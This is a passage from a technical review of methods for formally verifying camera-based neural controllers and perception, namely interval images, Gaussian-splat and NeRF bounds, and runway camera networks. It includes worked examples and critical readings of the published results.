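The paper says CamVerif would prove all these scenes safe if it had enough time. That goes further than the theorem, which guarantees that the search ends with a correct verdict but not that the verdict is "safe". Until a run finishes, there may still be a real collision in the part it hasn't searched.

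The counts for PineTree are also hard to reconcile with the shorter run in the same scene, which starts from the same cube. The run to 6.5 metres ruled out 18 directions at its nine nodes, leaving one path. A longer run with the same settings would begin along that path and rule out the same 18 directions, but the paper reports only four in total for the longer run. The other tree scene has the same problem, with 17 directions ruled out in the short run and 15 in the long one. Some setting must have changed, such as the step length or the time allowed for each query, and the paper doesn't explain the change. Distance alone therefore can't explain the fall from 67% to 1% in PineTree.

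### What splitting costs

When a cube is too large for a clear answer, the obvious response is to divide it into smaller cubes. Cutting each side into n parts divides the pixel shifts by n but produces n³ cubes, so halving the sides gives eight and cutting them into thirds gives 27.

Computing time rises quickly near obstacles. At a distance of one metre, a piece has to be one millimetre wide to have the 0.07-pixel shift that a one-centimetre cube has at ten metres, so each cube must be split into 1,000 pieces. At three minutes each, the time CamVerif took for the starting cube in the Buildings scene, their interval images would take 50 hours for a single node. The actual time should be somewhat shorter, since each triangle has fewer different outlines within a smaller piece.

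The program could leave the cube's depth uncut and make 100 long pieces instead of 1,000 small ones, because forward movement shifts the picture much less than sideways or vertical movement. Points near the edge of the image could still shift by up to a quarter of a pixel at one metre. CamVerif's splitting procedure cuts all three sides equally.

CamVerif limits computation mainly by splitting nodes only after it finds a possible collision. In the safe env2 run, it used 240 pieces. Splitting each of the 84 nodes into eight from the start would have produced 672 pieces and might not have removed all the spurious collisions.

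Splitting would take far longer if orientation were also uncertain, because orientation adds three angles to the three position coordinates. Cutting each of the six ranges into n parts gives n⁶ pieces, which is 64 for halves and 729 for thirds. At three minutes per piece, 729 interval images would take about 36 hours. If the starting angles are known exactly and every turn is by a fixed amount, the angles need no splitting and there are only n³ pieces.

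Uncertain angles are also harder to handle than uncertain positions, because distance doesn't reduce their effect. When the camera turns sideways by a small angle φ, in radians, points near the centre of the image move by about l·φ/pw pixels. For the drone's camera, that is 1.2 pixels per degree. One degree of uncertainty in the drone's heading would therefore shift a building on the horizon more than the one-centimetre cube shifts a post one metre away. Reducing this shift to 0.07 of a pixel would take about 18 slices per degree of heading.

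## Bounding every view of a scene made of Gaussian splats

The depth-union method lets the camera move but not turn, and it needs a scene built from triangles. *Abstract Rendering*, by Li and colleagues, also covers rotations, and its scenes are made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Its tests measure the width of the pixel ranges directly for several sizes of region, so they show the effect of region size more clearly than the drone tests did, but they do not include a vehicle that steers by the images.

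### How blobs become a picture

A Gaussian splat scene can contain hundreds of thousands of blobs. Each has a centre, a colour, an opacity between 0 and 1, and a covariance matrix, which describes how far the blob stretches in each direction. Each blob is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve. A training program adjusts all these numbers until the rendered pictures match photographs of the scene.

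The renderer computes the colour of a pixel in four steps.

1. It shifts and rotates every blob, so that the blob's position is relative to the camera.

2. It flattens each blob into an elliptical splat on the image plane. It also records the blob's depth, the distance of its centre in front of the camera along the viewing direction.

3. It computes each splat's opacity at the pixel,

   a = o · exp(−q/2),

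   where o is the blob's own opacity and q measures how far the pixel lies from the splat's centre, relative to the splat's spread. For a round splat with a spread of 2 pixels, q is (distance/2)². If o is 0.8, then a is 0.8 at the centre and 0.49 two pixels away. For an elliptical splat, the formula for q contains the inverse of the flattened covariance matrix.

4. It sorts the splats by depth and blends them from front to back. Each splat adds its colour times a, times the share of light that the splats in front let through. A splat with opacity a lets through 1 − a.

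Suppose a red splat with a = 0.8 lies in front of a green one with a = 0.5. The pixel's red value is 0.8 and its green value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the green splat were in front, the green value would be 0.5 and the red value 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Splats do not snap to the pixel grid as the corners of the drone's triangles do, so shifting a splat by a tenth of a pixel changes the colours around it only slightly. The four steps can produce a jump only when two blobs swap places in the depth order. A camera that moves without turning cannot cause a swap, because every depth changes by the same amount. With a fixed orientation, the picture therefore changes continuously with position, and a small enough region guarantees narrow true ranges at every pixel, which the triangle renderer cannot guarantee.

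### Straight lines through the renderer

AbstractSplat, a program by Li and colleagues, carries bounds through the four steps much as CROWN does through a network. For each intermediate number, it keeps a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the camera's position and angles. It uses CROWN itself for the ordinary operations.

For example, when z is between −1 and 0, the exponential in step 3, exp(z), lies below the line joining its endpoints, 1 + 0.632z, and above its tangent at the midpoint, 0.910 + 0.607z. These two lines are at most 0.09 apart. On the half from −0.5 to 0, lines constructed the same way are at most 0.027 apart, so halving the interval cuts the maximum gap by more than two-thirds.

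Li and colleagues call a function linearly over-approximable if piecewise linear bounds can enclose it to within any chosen error on any closed, bounded set of inputs. They prove that every continuous function has this property. The proof relies on dividing the input set into small enough pieces, but it doesn't establish how many pieces a given error requires. Two of the renderer's operations, matrix inversion and sorting, produce such loose bounds that the program replaces both operations.

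### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The textbook formula for the inverse of a 2-by-2 matrix rearranges the four entries and divides them by the determinant. If the entries are uncertain, so is the determinant, and dividing by a range that comes close to zero gives very large values. The formula also uses each entry more than once, and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as if it could vary independently.

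The replacement, MatrixInv, starts from a matrix whose inverse is easy to find. Let X be the uncertain matrix.

1. Choose a fixed matrix X₀ in the middle of X's range and compute its inverse.
2. Express the difference as D = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹.
3. Check that the size of D stays below 1. If it doesn't, split the camera's range and try again on each part.
4. Compute the sum X₀⁻¹(I + D + D² + … + Dᵏ), where I is the identity matrix. This needs only additions and multiplications of uncertain numbers.
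5. Bound the terms left out. Their total size is at most ‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖D‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖D‖). Subtract this from the sum for the lower bound and add it for the upper bound.

The same steps work for a single number. If v lies between 0.8 and 1.2, take 1 as the reference, so that D = 1 − v lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With k = 2, the sum at v = 0.8 is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24, and the omitted terms add up to at most 0.2³/0.8 = 0.01. The upper bound is therefore 1.25, which equals the true value, 1/0.8. AbstractSplat uses k = 8 by default, which would reduce the 0.01 to less than 0.000001.

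In one example with a 2-by-2 matrix, the textbook formula gave bounds 1.22 apart and MatrixInv gave bounds 0.70 apart. Random sampling found a spread of 0.66, so MatrixInv overestimated the range only slightly.

Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their covariance matrices are close to having no inverse. In an example from Li and colleagues, the first entry of the covariance matrix varies by only about 1%, from 0.3158 to 0.3196, but the bounds on the corresponding entry of the inverse run from 37.9 to 51.9. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs made the pixel ranges visibly narrower. A designer can therefore choose a scene that is easier to bound, provided it still matches the photographs.

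### Sorting blobs whose depths overlap

Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at a pixel. The first is at depth x and the second at x + 1, where x is anywhere from 9 to 11. The first blob is always nearer, so the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This example is adapted from one in the later, NeurIPS version of the paper by Li and colleagues, with the depths moved in front of the camera.

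Interval arithmetic gives the depths as [9, 11] and [10, 12]. These overlap, so they don't determine which blob is in front, and the analysis has to use an opacity of [0.5, 0.8] for both the front and back positions. The lowest brightness is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the highest is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white. The 1.2 comes from counting the 0.8 blob in both positions while letting as much light through the front position as the 0.5 blob would.

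The replacement compares the blobs in pairs and never builds a sorted list. Li and colleagues first called it BlendInd.

1. For each pair of blobs i and j, set an indicator to 1 if j is nearer to the camera than i, and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each blob i, multiply together the factors 1 − aⱼ × indicator over all the blobs j. A blob behind i contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. The product is the share of i's light that reaches the camera.
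3. Add up each blob's colour times its opacity times this share.

For any single camera position, the result is the same as with sorting. In the example, the indicators depend on the difference between x and x + 1. Linear bounds keep x as a variable, so it cancels and the difference is exactly 1. Both indicators are then certain, and the brightness is exactly 0.9.

The gain is smaller when the order really is uncertain, as it can be when the camera turns. Each indicator may then be 0 or 1, and an analysis that treats the two as independent gets a brightness between 0.5 and 1.3, wider than the sorted version's range. Splitting the camera's range where the blobs swap order would restore the exact answer on both sides, but a large scene can contain a huge number of swaps. Still, in a test with three blobs, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.6526 with sorting to 0.575 with pairs.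 The highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining overestimation to the repeated multiplications in step 2. If a hundred blobs lie in front of a surface and each blocks between 0.9% and 1.1% of the light, the computed share of light that gets through all of them lies between 33% and 40%. As the camera moves, some of these blobs probably block more light while others block less, so the true range is narrower.

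Comparing every pair of blobs also takes a lot of computation. A scene with 113,368 blobs has about 13 billion ordered pairs, and the program needs the comparisons for every part of the image. AbstractSplat divides the image into small tiles and processes the blobs in batches on a graphics processor. In one test, raising the batch size from 2,000 to 30,000 blobs cut the time from 256 to 91 seconds but doubled memory use to about 21 gigabytes.

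### What happens when the range grows

Li and colleagues measure precision with the mean pixel gap. A pixel's gap is √(r² + g² + b²), where r, g and b are the widths of its red, green and blue ranges on a scale from 0 to 1. They average this gap over the image and also report the largest gap at any single pixel. Neither can exceed √3, about 1.73, at which point nothing is known about the colour. The interval image of the red triangle described earlier, with 46 pixels of uncertain green and blue, has a largest gap of 1.41 and a mean gap of 0.027.

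They also rendered pictures from random camera positions and recorded the range of colours at each pixel. Sampling can miss extreme cases, so the true range lies between the sampled range and the computed one.

The scenes include a Lego bulldozer, a simulated airport, and a garden and a tree stump reconstructed from real photographs. Li and colleagues made the PineTree and OSM city scenes by training Gaussians on pictures of the triangle scenes from the CamVerif tests. The table shows 9 of their 13 runs.

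| Scene | Camera movement | Pieces | Image | Time | Mean gap, computed | Mean gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PineTree | 2 m along one axis | 10 | 72 × 72 | 246 s | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| PineTree | 10 m along one axis | 100 | 72 × 72 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| PineTree | 10 m along one axis | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Bulldozer | 0.1 rad of yaw | 10 | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
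| Bulldozer | 0.3 rad of yaw | 60 | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Garden | 5 cm along one axis | 1 | 100 × 100 | 306 s | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Stump | 2 mm along all axes | 1 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| City | 1 cm and 0.001 rad, all axes | 1 | 48 × 48 | 143 s | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| City | 2 cm and 0.002 rad, all axes | 1 | 48 × 48 | 145 s | 1.19 | 0.07 |

The exact widths of these regions are unclear. The first version of the paper defines the movements as radii, so 1 cm would mean a cube 2 cm across. The NeurIPS version lists the two-metre PineTree result as a full range, which would make the regions half as wide.

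The two city runs best show the effect of region size because they differ only in the range of movement. Doubling the range raised both gaps by roughly three-quarters, the sampled gap from 0.04 to 0.07 and the computed gap from 0.69 to 1.19. The computed gap was about 17 times the sampled one in both runs. Sampling underestimates the true gap, but probably not by that much, so most of the computed gap seems to be overestimation. With a mean gap of 1.19, the interval image contains little information that a network could use.

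The two ten-metre runs in PineTree isolate the effect of splitting. Using 200 pieces instead of 100 reduced the computed gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and its excess over the sampled gap by about a fifth, but took 71% longer. The gain looks small partly because Li and colleagues merge the pieces into one interval image at the end, so the gap can never fall below the true range over the full ten metres. A safety analysis could run the network on each piece separately and keep the narrower ranges.

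Li and colleagues also cite the bulldozer's yaw runs as evidence that splitting helps. In the second run, each piece covered half as much rotation, but the total range was three times as large, and the computed gap rose. Its excess over the sampled gap fell from 0.29 to 0.17. This fits their claim, but the runs don't isolate the effect of splitting because the total range also changed.

### The claimed speed-up over the triangle method

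The paper reports that AbstractSplat is 2 to 14 times as fast as "the only existing abstract image method for mesh-based scenes" while "preserving precision". That method is the interval-image program of Habeeb and colleagues. The comparison uses two views of PineTree and two of the city, all at 49 by 49 pixels. In each pair of numbers below, the splat result comes first, then the triangle result.

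| View | Movement, all axes | Time | Speed-up | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PineTree 1 | 1 cm | 125 s, 222 s | 1.8 | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.74, 1.25 |
| PineTree 1 | 2 cm | 124 s, 251 s | 2.0 | 0.24, 0.05 | 1.54, 1.25 |
| PineTree 2 | 1 cm | 84 s, 110 s | 1.3 | 0.07, 0.03 | 1.36, 1.62 |
| PineTree 2 | 2 cm | 88 s, 120 s | 1.4 | 0.14, 0.03 | 1.60, 1.62 |
| City 1 | 1 cm | 105 s, 26 min | 15 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.66, 1.59 |
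| City 1 | 3 cm | 111 s, 29 min | 16 | 0.32, 0.14 | 1.54, 1.65 |
| City 2 | 1 cm | 108 s, 26 min | 14 | 0.11, 0.10 | 0.84, 1.60 |
| City 2 | 3 cm | 104 s, 29 min | 17 | 0.30, 0.12 | 1.63, 1.65 |

AbstractSplat was faster in every row, by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The results support the claim about precision less strongly, because the splat method's mean gap was never smaller than the triangle method's, and in PineTree 1 it was nearly five times as large once the movement reached 2 cm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mean gap can become larger as the range grows, and point instead to the largest gap, which was smaller in seven of the eight rows.

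However, the largest gap depends on the renderer as well as the bounds. When a triangle's edge shifts by a seventh of a pixel, about one in seven of the pixels along it flips completely. When a soft edge shifts by the same amount, all the pixels along it change by roughly a seventh of the contrast. The average change is the same, but the largest is far smaller for the soft edge. A fair comparison of precision would measure each method against the tightest possible ranges for its own scene, but this comparison includes no sampled gaps for these views. Running a steering network on the two sets of images would show which kind of uncertainty matters more for a vehicle's decisions, but the comparison doesn't do this either.

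The times have a similar problem. AbstractSplat runs on a GPU, while the triangle method uses geometric calculations that probably ran on a CPU. Habeeb and colleagues' own city tests took about 12 minutes per node on average, including the network queries, whereas in this comparison their method took 26 minutes for the interval image alone. The cubes and camera positions differed, so this doesn't show that the comparison was unfair, but using the 12-minute figure, the speed-up would be about sevenfold.

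Li and colleagues suggest using the time saved to split the range and tighten the bounds. At the listed speeds, the extra pieces would often use up all of that time. Halving the 2 cm range in PineTree 1 along all three axes gives eight pieces, which would take about 17 minutes, four times as long as the triangle method. For the 3 cm range in City 1, 27 pieces would take 47 minutes, compared with 29 for the triangle method. Splitting that range only along the two axes perpendicular to the line of sight would give nine pieces and take about 16 minutes, so the splat method could still be faster there.

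The triangle method's mean gap hardly changed with region size, although the pixel shifts calculated earlier suggest that doubling the cube should make about twice as many pixels uncertain. Perhaps a few long outlines account for most of the uncertain pixels and no other long outline crossed a pixel boundary. Some of the method's loose ranges, such as those along the diagonals of walls, may also depend little on region size once a corner has jumped.

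Only AbstractSplat could analyse rotations, but its ranges were wide. A rotation of 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees, gave a mean gap of 0.51 in both city views. Such a turn would shift the picture from the drone's camera by only about 0.07 of a pixel, according to the earlier calculation. Uncertain depth orders may be one reason for the wide ranges, since these are the runs in which blobs can swap places.

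### A second scene type and a disputed 3%

The NeurIPS version by Li and colleagues drops the comparison with triangles and adds neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and an opacity. To colour a pixel, the renderer evaluates the network at points along a ray and blends the results from front to back.

The points on a ray always have the same order, so the program can use a simpler blending formula. At each point, starting from the farthest, it replaces the colour so far, C, with a·c + (1 − a)·C, where a and c are that point's opacity and colour. Each opacity appears in only one step, which preserves more of the dependencies. In an example with five points, this gave a brightness range of [0.826, 0.926], compared with [0.780, 1.029] for the usual formula and [0.831, 0.922] from sampling.

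The formula would also suit the drone because its camera never turns, so the Gaussians in a splat scene would keep their depth order. Li and colleagues say the formula applies to splats when the camera only translates, though they attribute only their NeRF results to it.

The NeRF ranges were narrower than the splat ranges in all nine tests. For a two-metre movement in PineTree, the mean gap was 0.23 with a NeRF and 0.27 with splats, and the sampled gap was 0.06. For a 50 cm movement in the garden, the mean gap was 0.37 with a NeRF and 0.53 with splats, and the sampled gap was 0.34. The 0.53 is less than half the 1.10 listed earlier for a movement of only 5 cm, perhaps because the later run used many small pieces.

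In their conference abstract, Li and colleagues report an overestimation of "up to 3%" compared with sampling, and their project page gives the same limit. But the computed mean gaps in the paper's table are 1.0 to 4.5 times the sampled ones. Even as a share of the largest possible gap, 1.73, the excess reaches 21% in one airport test, so 3% is not an upper limit and can only describe the best cases.

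Both versions can also vary the scene itself, which had to stay fixed in the drone proofs. In the NeurIPS version, doubling the uncertainty in the positions of two roadside trees raised the mean gap from 0.27 to 0.41 and the sampled gap from 0.11 to 0.25. Such ranges could represent an obstacle that moves or one whose exact position is unknown.

### Certified networks, but no control loop

The NeurIPS version also feeds the interval images to neural networks. In the main test, a camera circles an aeroplane, a car or a truck, and CROWN checks whether a classifier labels the object correctly in every picture taken from each small section of the circle.

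For the aeroplane, Li and colleagues divided the circle into 62,832 sections, each 0.0001 radians long. The camera was 40 metres away, so it moved about 4 mm within a section. The program certified 74.5% of the sections, while sampling found no mistakes in 96.0%. The run took 19 hours, or about a second per section. For the truck, the program certified 31.9% of the sections, while sampling found no mistakes in 71.8%. The uncertified sections where sampling found no mistakes include some where the bounds were too loose, and perhaps some with rare mistakes that sampling missed.

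They also certified networks that estimate the camera's position or detect an object. In the splat scene with the aeroplane, the position estimate was provably within 20% of the true value in 23.3% of the sections, and sampling found no larger error in 52.4% of them.

None of these tests includes a control loop. The conference slides by Li and colleagues describe the system as an "open loop vision pipeline", in which the network's output never affects the next camera position. The first version of the paper lists closed-loop verification as future work, and the NeurIPS version still includes the certification of visual control functions in its future work. Estornell and colleagues use linear pixel bounds inside a control loop, but for simpler scenes.

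The guarantees also apply only to the reconstructed scene, so the pixel ranges don't include reconstruction error. The typical colour error, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios, is about 12% of the full range for the garden and about 3% for PineTree. The pixel ranges also leave out the error the renderer introduces when it flattens the blobs. *3DGEER*, a paper on exact splat rendering, notes that this approximation reduces accuracy, especially for cameras with a wide field of view.

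CamVerif's search could probably use these images with little change, since it needs only a range for each colour value. But its exact fallback would no longer work, because almost every camera position in a splat scene produces a slightly different picture, which leaves no useful invariant regions. The search would still be sound, but it would need another way to settle the pieces that are still undecided after splitting.

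## Writing the camera as a neural network: aircraft landing on a runway

An interval image loses the relations between pixels before verification begins. One way to keep them is to avoid building a set of images. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote the camera as a neural network, with weights derived from geometry rather than training, and placed it in front of the network that steers a landing aircraft. The verifier then analyzes a single function from the aircraft's state to a control action.

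This is possible because the scene is simple. The runway is two parallel lines on flat ground, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and the camera records only black or white. Four numbers describe the aircraft: its sideways position x, its altitude y, its distance z along the runway and its pitch θ.

### From the state to image coordinates

A straight line stays straight in a pinhole image, so the two ends of a runway border determine every pixel it crosses. An end at (X, 0, Z) on the ground appears at

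column = u + F(X + x) / (Z cos θ + z)

row = v − F(Z sin θ + y) / (Z cos θ + z),

where F is the focal length in pixels and (u, v) is the centre of the image.

In an example with a 16-by-16 image and an invented focal length of 200 pixels, the aircraft is level on the centreline, with y = 30 and z = 1,000. The near end of the left border, 20 metres to the side, falls at column 8 − 4 = 4 and row 8 − 6 = 2. The far end falls at column 7 and row 6.5.

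A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it cannot reproduce these divisions, sines and cosines exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry leave them outside the network and describe the aircraft by the image coordinates of the near end, (ζ1, ζ2), and the far end, (ζ3, ζ4). They add a fifth number, ζ5 = ζ1ζ4 − ζ2ζ3, because the next step needs these products and a ReLU network cannot multiply its inputs.

The printed formulas rotate the runway about its own near end instead of about the camera. At the near end Z is 0, so θ drops out, and tilting the aircraft does not move that end of the runway in the image, although it would with a real camera. Any proof based on these formulas has the same discrepancy.

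### Testing whether a pixel lights up

A pixel is a square, and the network lights it if the border crosses one of its four edges. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel edge from A = (Ax, Ay) to B = (Bx, By), the network computes

O1 = ζ1(Ay − By) + ζ2(Bx − Ax) + AxBy − AyBx

O3 = Ay(ζ3 − ζ1) − Ax(ζ4 − ζ2) + ζ5.

O2 is O1 with the far end of the border in place of the near end, and O4 is O3 with B in place of A. The signs of O1 and O2 show which side of the edge each end of the border is on. The signs of O3 and O4 show which side of the border each of A and B is on. Since the pixel's corners never move, all four are weighted sums of the ζs, which a network layer can compute.

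The network compares the signs of a and b by computing |a| + |b| − |a + b|, which is positive when the signs are opposite and zero otherwise. An absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the absolute value of their difference, so it needs only ReLUs too.

In the example, ζ5 is 4 × 6.5 − 2 × 7 = 12. For the vertical edge from (5, 3) to (5, 4), O1 to O4 are 1, −2, −1.5 and 1.5. The values in each pair have opposite signs, and the comparisons give 2 and 3. The smaller, 2, is positive, so the border crosses this edge.

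The whole construction takes 68 ReLU neurons per pixel for each border. A 16-by-16 image of both borders therefore needs 34,816.

### Which steps are exact

| Step | Where it happens | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the ends of a border | outside the network | yes |
| Computing ζ5 | outside the network | for one state, but loose for a range of states |
| Finding the sides, O1 to O4 | weighted sums | yes |
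| Comparing signs | ReLUs | yes |
| Setting the pixel to 0 or 1 | ReLUs | no |

The network cannot produce exactly the same images as the camera, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. In the example, the network outputs 2 where the camera outputs 1. No ReLU network can match the camera everywhere, because its output changes continuously while a black-and-white pixel jumps between 0 and 1, though a steep ramp can approximate the jump. In a 2026 version of the camera network, Santa Cruz and colleagues add a separate threshold at the end, which gives zeros and ones but is not a ReLU operation. The edge test also misses a line that fits inside one pixel, because the line crosses none of the pixel's edges.

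ζ5 is loose because the verifier receives it as a separate input and loses its link to the other four, as in the x − x example. If ζ1 to ζ4 each lie between 8 and 9, ζ5 can be anything from −17 to 17.

### Cells, actions and queries

The drone analysis followed one small region forward. NNLander-VeriF instead divides the whole space of image coordinates into cubes, called cells here, and checks the controller on each.

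1. It runs the combined network at the centre of every cell to find the action there.
2. It assumes that the action anywhere in a cell differs from the centre's by at most μ. From the aircraft's equations of motion, it works out which cells the aircraft could be in one step later.
3. A model checker, which searches the resulting map of cells, tests whether any path leads to an unsafe state. The program raises μ until the test fails and keeps the largest value that passed.
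4. For each cell, it asks a network verifier whether the action really does stay within μ of the centre's action for every input in that cell.

If the answer is yes for all the cells, the aircraft is safe. Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose this order because available tools give only loose bounds on how much a network's output can vary. It is easier to check a limit fixed in advance than to compute a tight one. (The printed loop overwrites its verdict at each cell, so as written only the last cell counts. The text makes clear that every cell has to pass.)

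A cell one pixel wide can be far larger than the drone's one-centimetre cubes. In the example, the near end moves from column 4 to column 5 as z grows from 1,000 to 1,333 metres, and one row corresponds to five metres of altitude. But because the cells are measured in pixels, the ends of the runway shift by the same amount in the image within every cell, whether the aircraft is near or far, while the drone's fixed cubes blurred nearby obstacles much more than distant ones.

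Smaller cells help because two aircraft in the same cell end up closer together after a step, and the controller's action varies less across the cell. But the experiment divides three coordinates, so halving the cell width along each requires eight times as many queries.

### What the landing experiment proved

The simulated aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second. Its controller is a network with two layers of 128 neurons, trained on example landings. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller takes in a 16-by-16 image and sets how fast the pitch changes. The grid has 16³ = 4,096 cells.

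Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried values of μ from 0.1 to 1.1. Building and checking the map of cells took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 for the largest. The verifier, PeregriNN, took an average of 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry plot times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, and report that the controller is safe.

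The result is weaker than it sounds because the model checker checked only 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds of flight or 50 metres, while the landing shown in the paper lasts about 1,000 steps. The final μ of 1.1 radians per second also lets the pitch rate differ from the centre's by up to 63 degrees per second, so a controller could behave erratically within a cell and still pass. As in the drone's OSM1 scene, the safety property seems to have been easy for the network to satisfy.

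For a cell one pixel wide and μ = 1.1, the published formulas for step 2 allow the aircraft to end up 5.3 units from where the action for the cell's centre leads. If those are grid units, the cells reachable in one step span two-thirds of the grid, and it is hard to see how a 20-step check could establish safety. Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive the formulas from equations in metres and radians and don't explain the conversion.

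### Two pixels that share a state

The experiment is limited, but the idea behind it has an advantage over interval images. Suppose a runway border crosses a row of pixels at a position p between 0.5 and 1.5. The border lights the first pixel if p is below 1 and the second if p is above 1. The controller adds the two pixel values and pulls up if the sum exceeds 1.7.

As with the dark post earlier, the sum is always 1, but the interval image allows any value up to 2, so the analysis cannot rule out that the aircraft pulls up.

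Now write the pixels as ReLU functions of p, with a ramp 0.1 pixels wide in place of the jump:

first = ReLU(10.5 − 10p) − ReLU(9.5 − 10p)

second = ReLU(10p − 9.5) − ReLU(10p − 10.5).

Straight-line bounds of the kind CROWN uses, applied to the full range of p, only show that the sum is at most 5.5, which is a looser bound than the interval image gives. Splitting the range at p = 1 lowers the bound to 1.5, which rules out pulling up. Splitting it at 0.95 and 1.05 gives exactly 1 on all three pieces, because no neuron switches on or off within a piece.

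A cut at precisely p = 1 would also make an interval image exact, but as with the red triangle, a slightly misplaced cut would leave one piece as uncertain as before. With the pixels written as functions of p, a cut at 0.99 still gives a limit of 1.6, which is good enough.

At p = 1, the ramp produces two half-lit pixels, which a black-and-white camera never does. A cell lying entirely inside the ramp would leave out the images the camera takes, so a proof there would not be sound for that camera.

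### What the method gives up

The camera network in NNLander-VeriF draws only the two borders of the runway. It does not model colours, objects that hide one another or other markings on the ground. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that their method cannot handle image noise and that the number of pixels limits it. Drawing the two borders at 640 by 480 pixels would take about 42 million ReLU neurons.

The method is also sound but not complete, so a failed query does not settle whether the aircraft is safe. The query may fail because the action varies by more than μ somewhere in the cell, but μ is the same for all cells, and a variation that would be dangerous near the unsafe region may be harmless elsewhere. The map of cells can also contain paths that no aircraft could fly. Unlike CamVerif, NNLander-VeriF has no procedure for tracing a suspected failure back to a real starting state.

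A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* has the same layout, with a learned image generator supplying the input to the controller of a taxiing aircraft.

### Using the camera network to locate the aircraft

A year later, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) applied their camera network to a different task. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* uses it to estimate the aircraft's position with a guaranteed limit on the error.

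For each cell of states, they compute bounds on the network's outputs and mark every pixel that the runway could light in a mask. The mask is half of an interval image because it records only the upper end of each pixel's range. In flight, the program lays each mask over the camera image and deletes everything outside it. A second filter checks whether the remaining pixels form lines at an angle and distance that the runway could have from that cell. The cell that passes both tests must contain the aircraft.

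An unverified estimator then computes the position from the cleaned image. If this position lies outside the cell, the program replaces it with the cell's centre. The error is at most 4Lδ, where δ is the radius of the cell and L bounds how much the state can change per unit change in the image coordinates.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and clutter does not touch any pixel that the runway could light from the correct cell.

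Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a model runway 30 cm long, using an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness. They prepared 27 cells, which together covered only 20 cm of height, 20 cm of distance and 0.2 radians of pitch. Each cell took about 20 minutes, for a total of nine hours. Halving the cell size in all three dimensions would produce 216 cells and take 72 hours. The camera recorded 1,320 images, and they report the errors for two of them as 0.078 and 0.045, in a measure that combines metres and radians.

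### Camera models since then

The 2026 version by Santa Cruz and colleagues handles any flat target made of polygons and all six coordinates of the camera's position and orientation. It lights a pixel if the pixel lies on the same side of every edge of a polygon. For a 640-by-480-pixel image of runway markings made of 19 polygons, one layer has 47 million nodes, but drawing the image takes 31 milliseconds.

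They use these images to train a network that estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, and then certify its error. For the model runway, the certified limits are 2.03 metres and 31 degrees. The test region is 1.2 metres wide, 1.2 metres high and 2.8 metres deep. An estimator that ignored the image and always gave the centre of this region would have lower maximum errors, 1.64 metres and 20 degrees, if position error is measured as straight-line distance. The limits for a road sign, 0.43 metres and 22 degrees, are better than such a guess.

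A deeper problem is that the proof relies on a Lipschitz constant for the camera, which the calculation sets to 1. The camera has no such constant because its pixels jump from one value to another, as they do in the drone's camera.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, avoid that assumption. They write the pose and each corner of the target's image as functions of the same variables, plus a bounded error, so a corner's position in a photograph limits the possible poses. The method allows some image noise, as long as the noise does not erase the target's edges.

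In a simulated landing with 200-by-200 images, the method divided the possible poses into 5,979 boxes for a target showing the runway number 30. Preparing the boxes took 1.9 hours. Masks then eliminated all but about 42 boxes per image, and the corners narrowed the result to 0.16% of the original volume, in 2.8 seconds. The result contained the true pose in all 100 trials. Because a pose has six dimensions, the small volume makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If all six ranges shrank by the same proportion, each would still be about a third of its original width.

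These pose estimators do not include the controller, so they do not show where an aircraft will fly. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) uses the tool Verse to compute reachable sets for a landing by the MiniHawk aircraft. One of its scenarios includes camera-based detection of the landing pad, and the computed set touches no obstacles.

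## Pixel bounds that vary with the state: pole, pendulum and two-link arm

The runway network preserves the link between pixels and the aircraft's state, but it needs 34,816 neurons to draw two lines in a 16-by-16 image. Estornell and colleagues preserve a simpler form of this link for scenes with coloured, moving objects. They give each pixel a lower and an upper bound, as an interval image does, but each bound is a linear function of the objects' movements instead of a fixed number. AbstractSplat computes similar bounds for splat scenes, but Estornell and colleagues also propagate theirs through a controller and the dynamics to get a reachable set.

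### One pixel crossed by an edge

Suppose the first pixel in a row covers positions 0 to 1 and the second covers 1 to 2. A black object on a white background covers everything to the left of its edge, at position p. Each pixel's brightness is the fraction of its width that the object leaves uncovered. The state is uncertain, so p can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

The first pixel's brightness falls from 0.5 to 0 as p rises to 1, then stays at 0. An interval image would record the range [0, 0.5]. Two parallel lines fit more closely:

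0.5 − 0.5p ≤ first pixel ≤ 0.75 − 0.5p.

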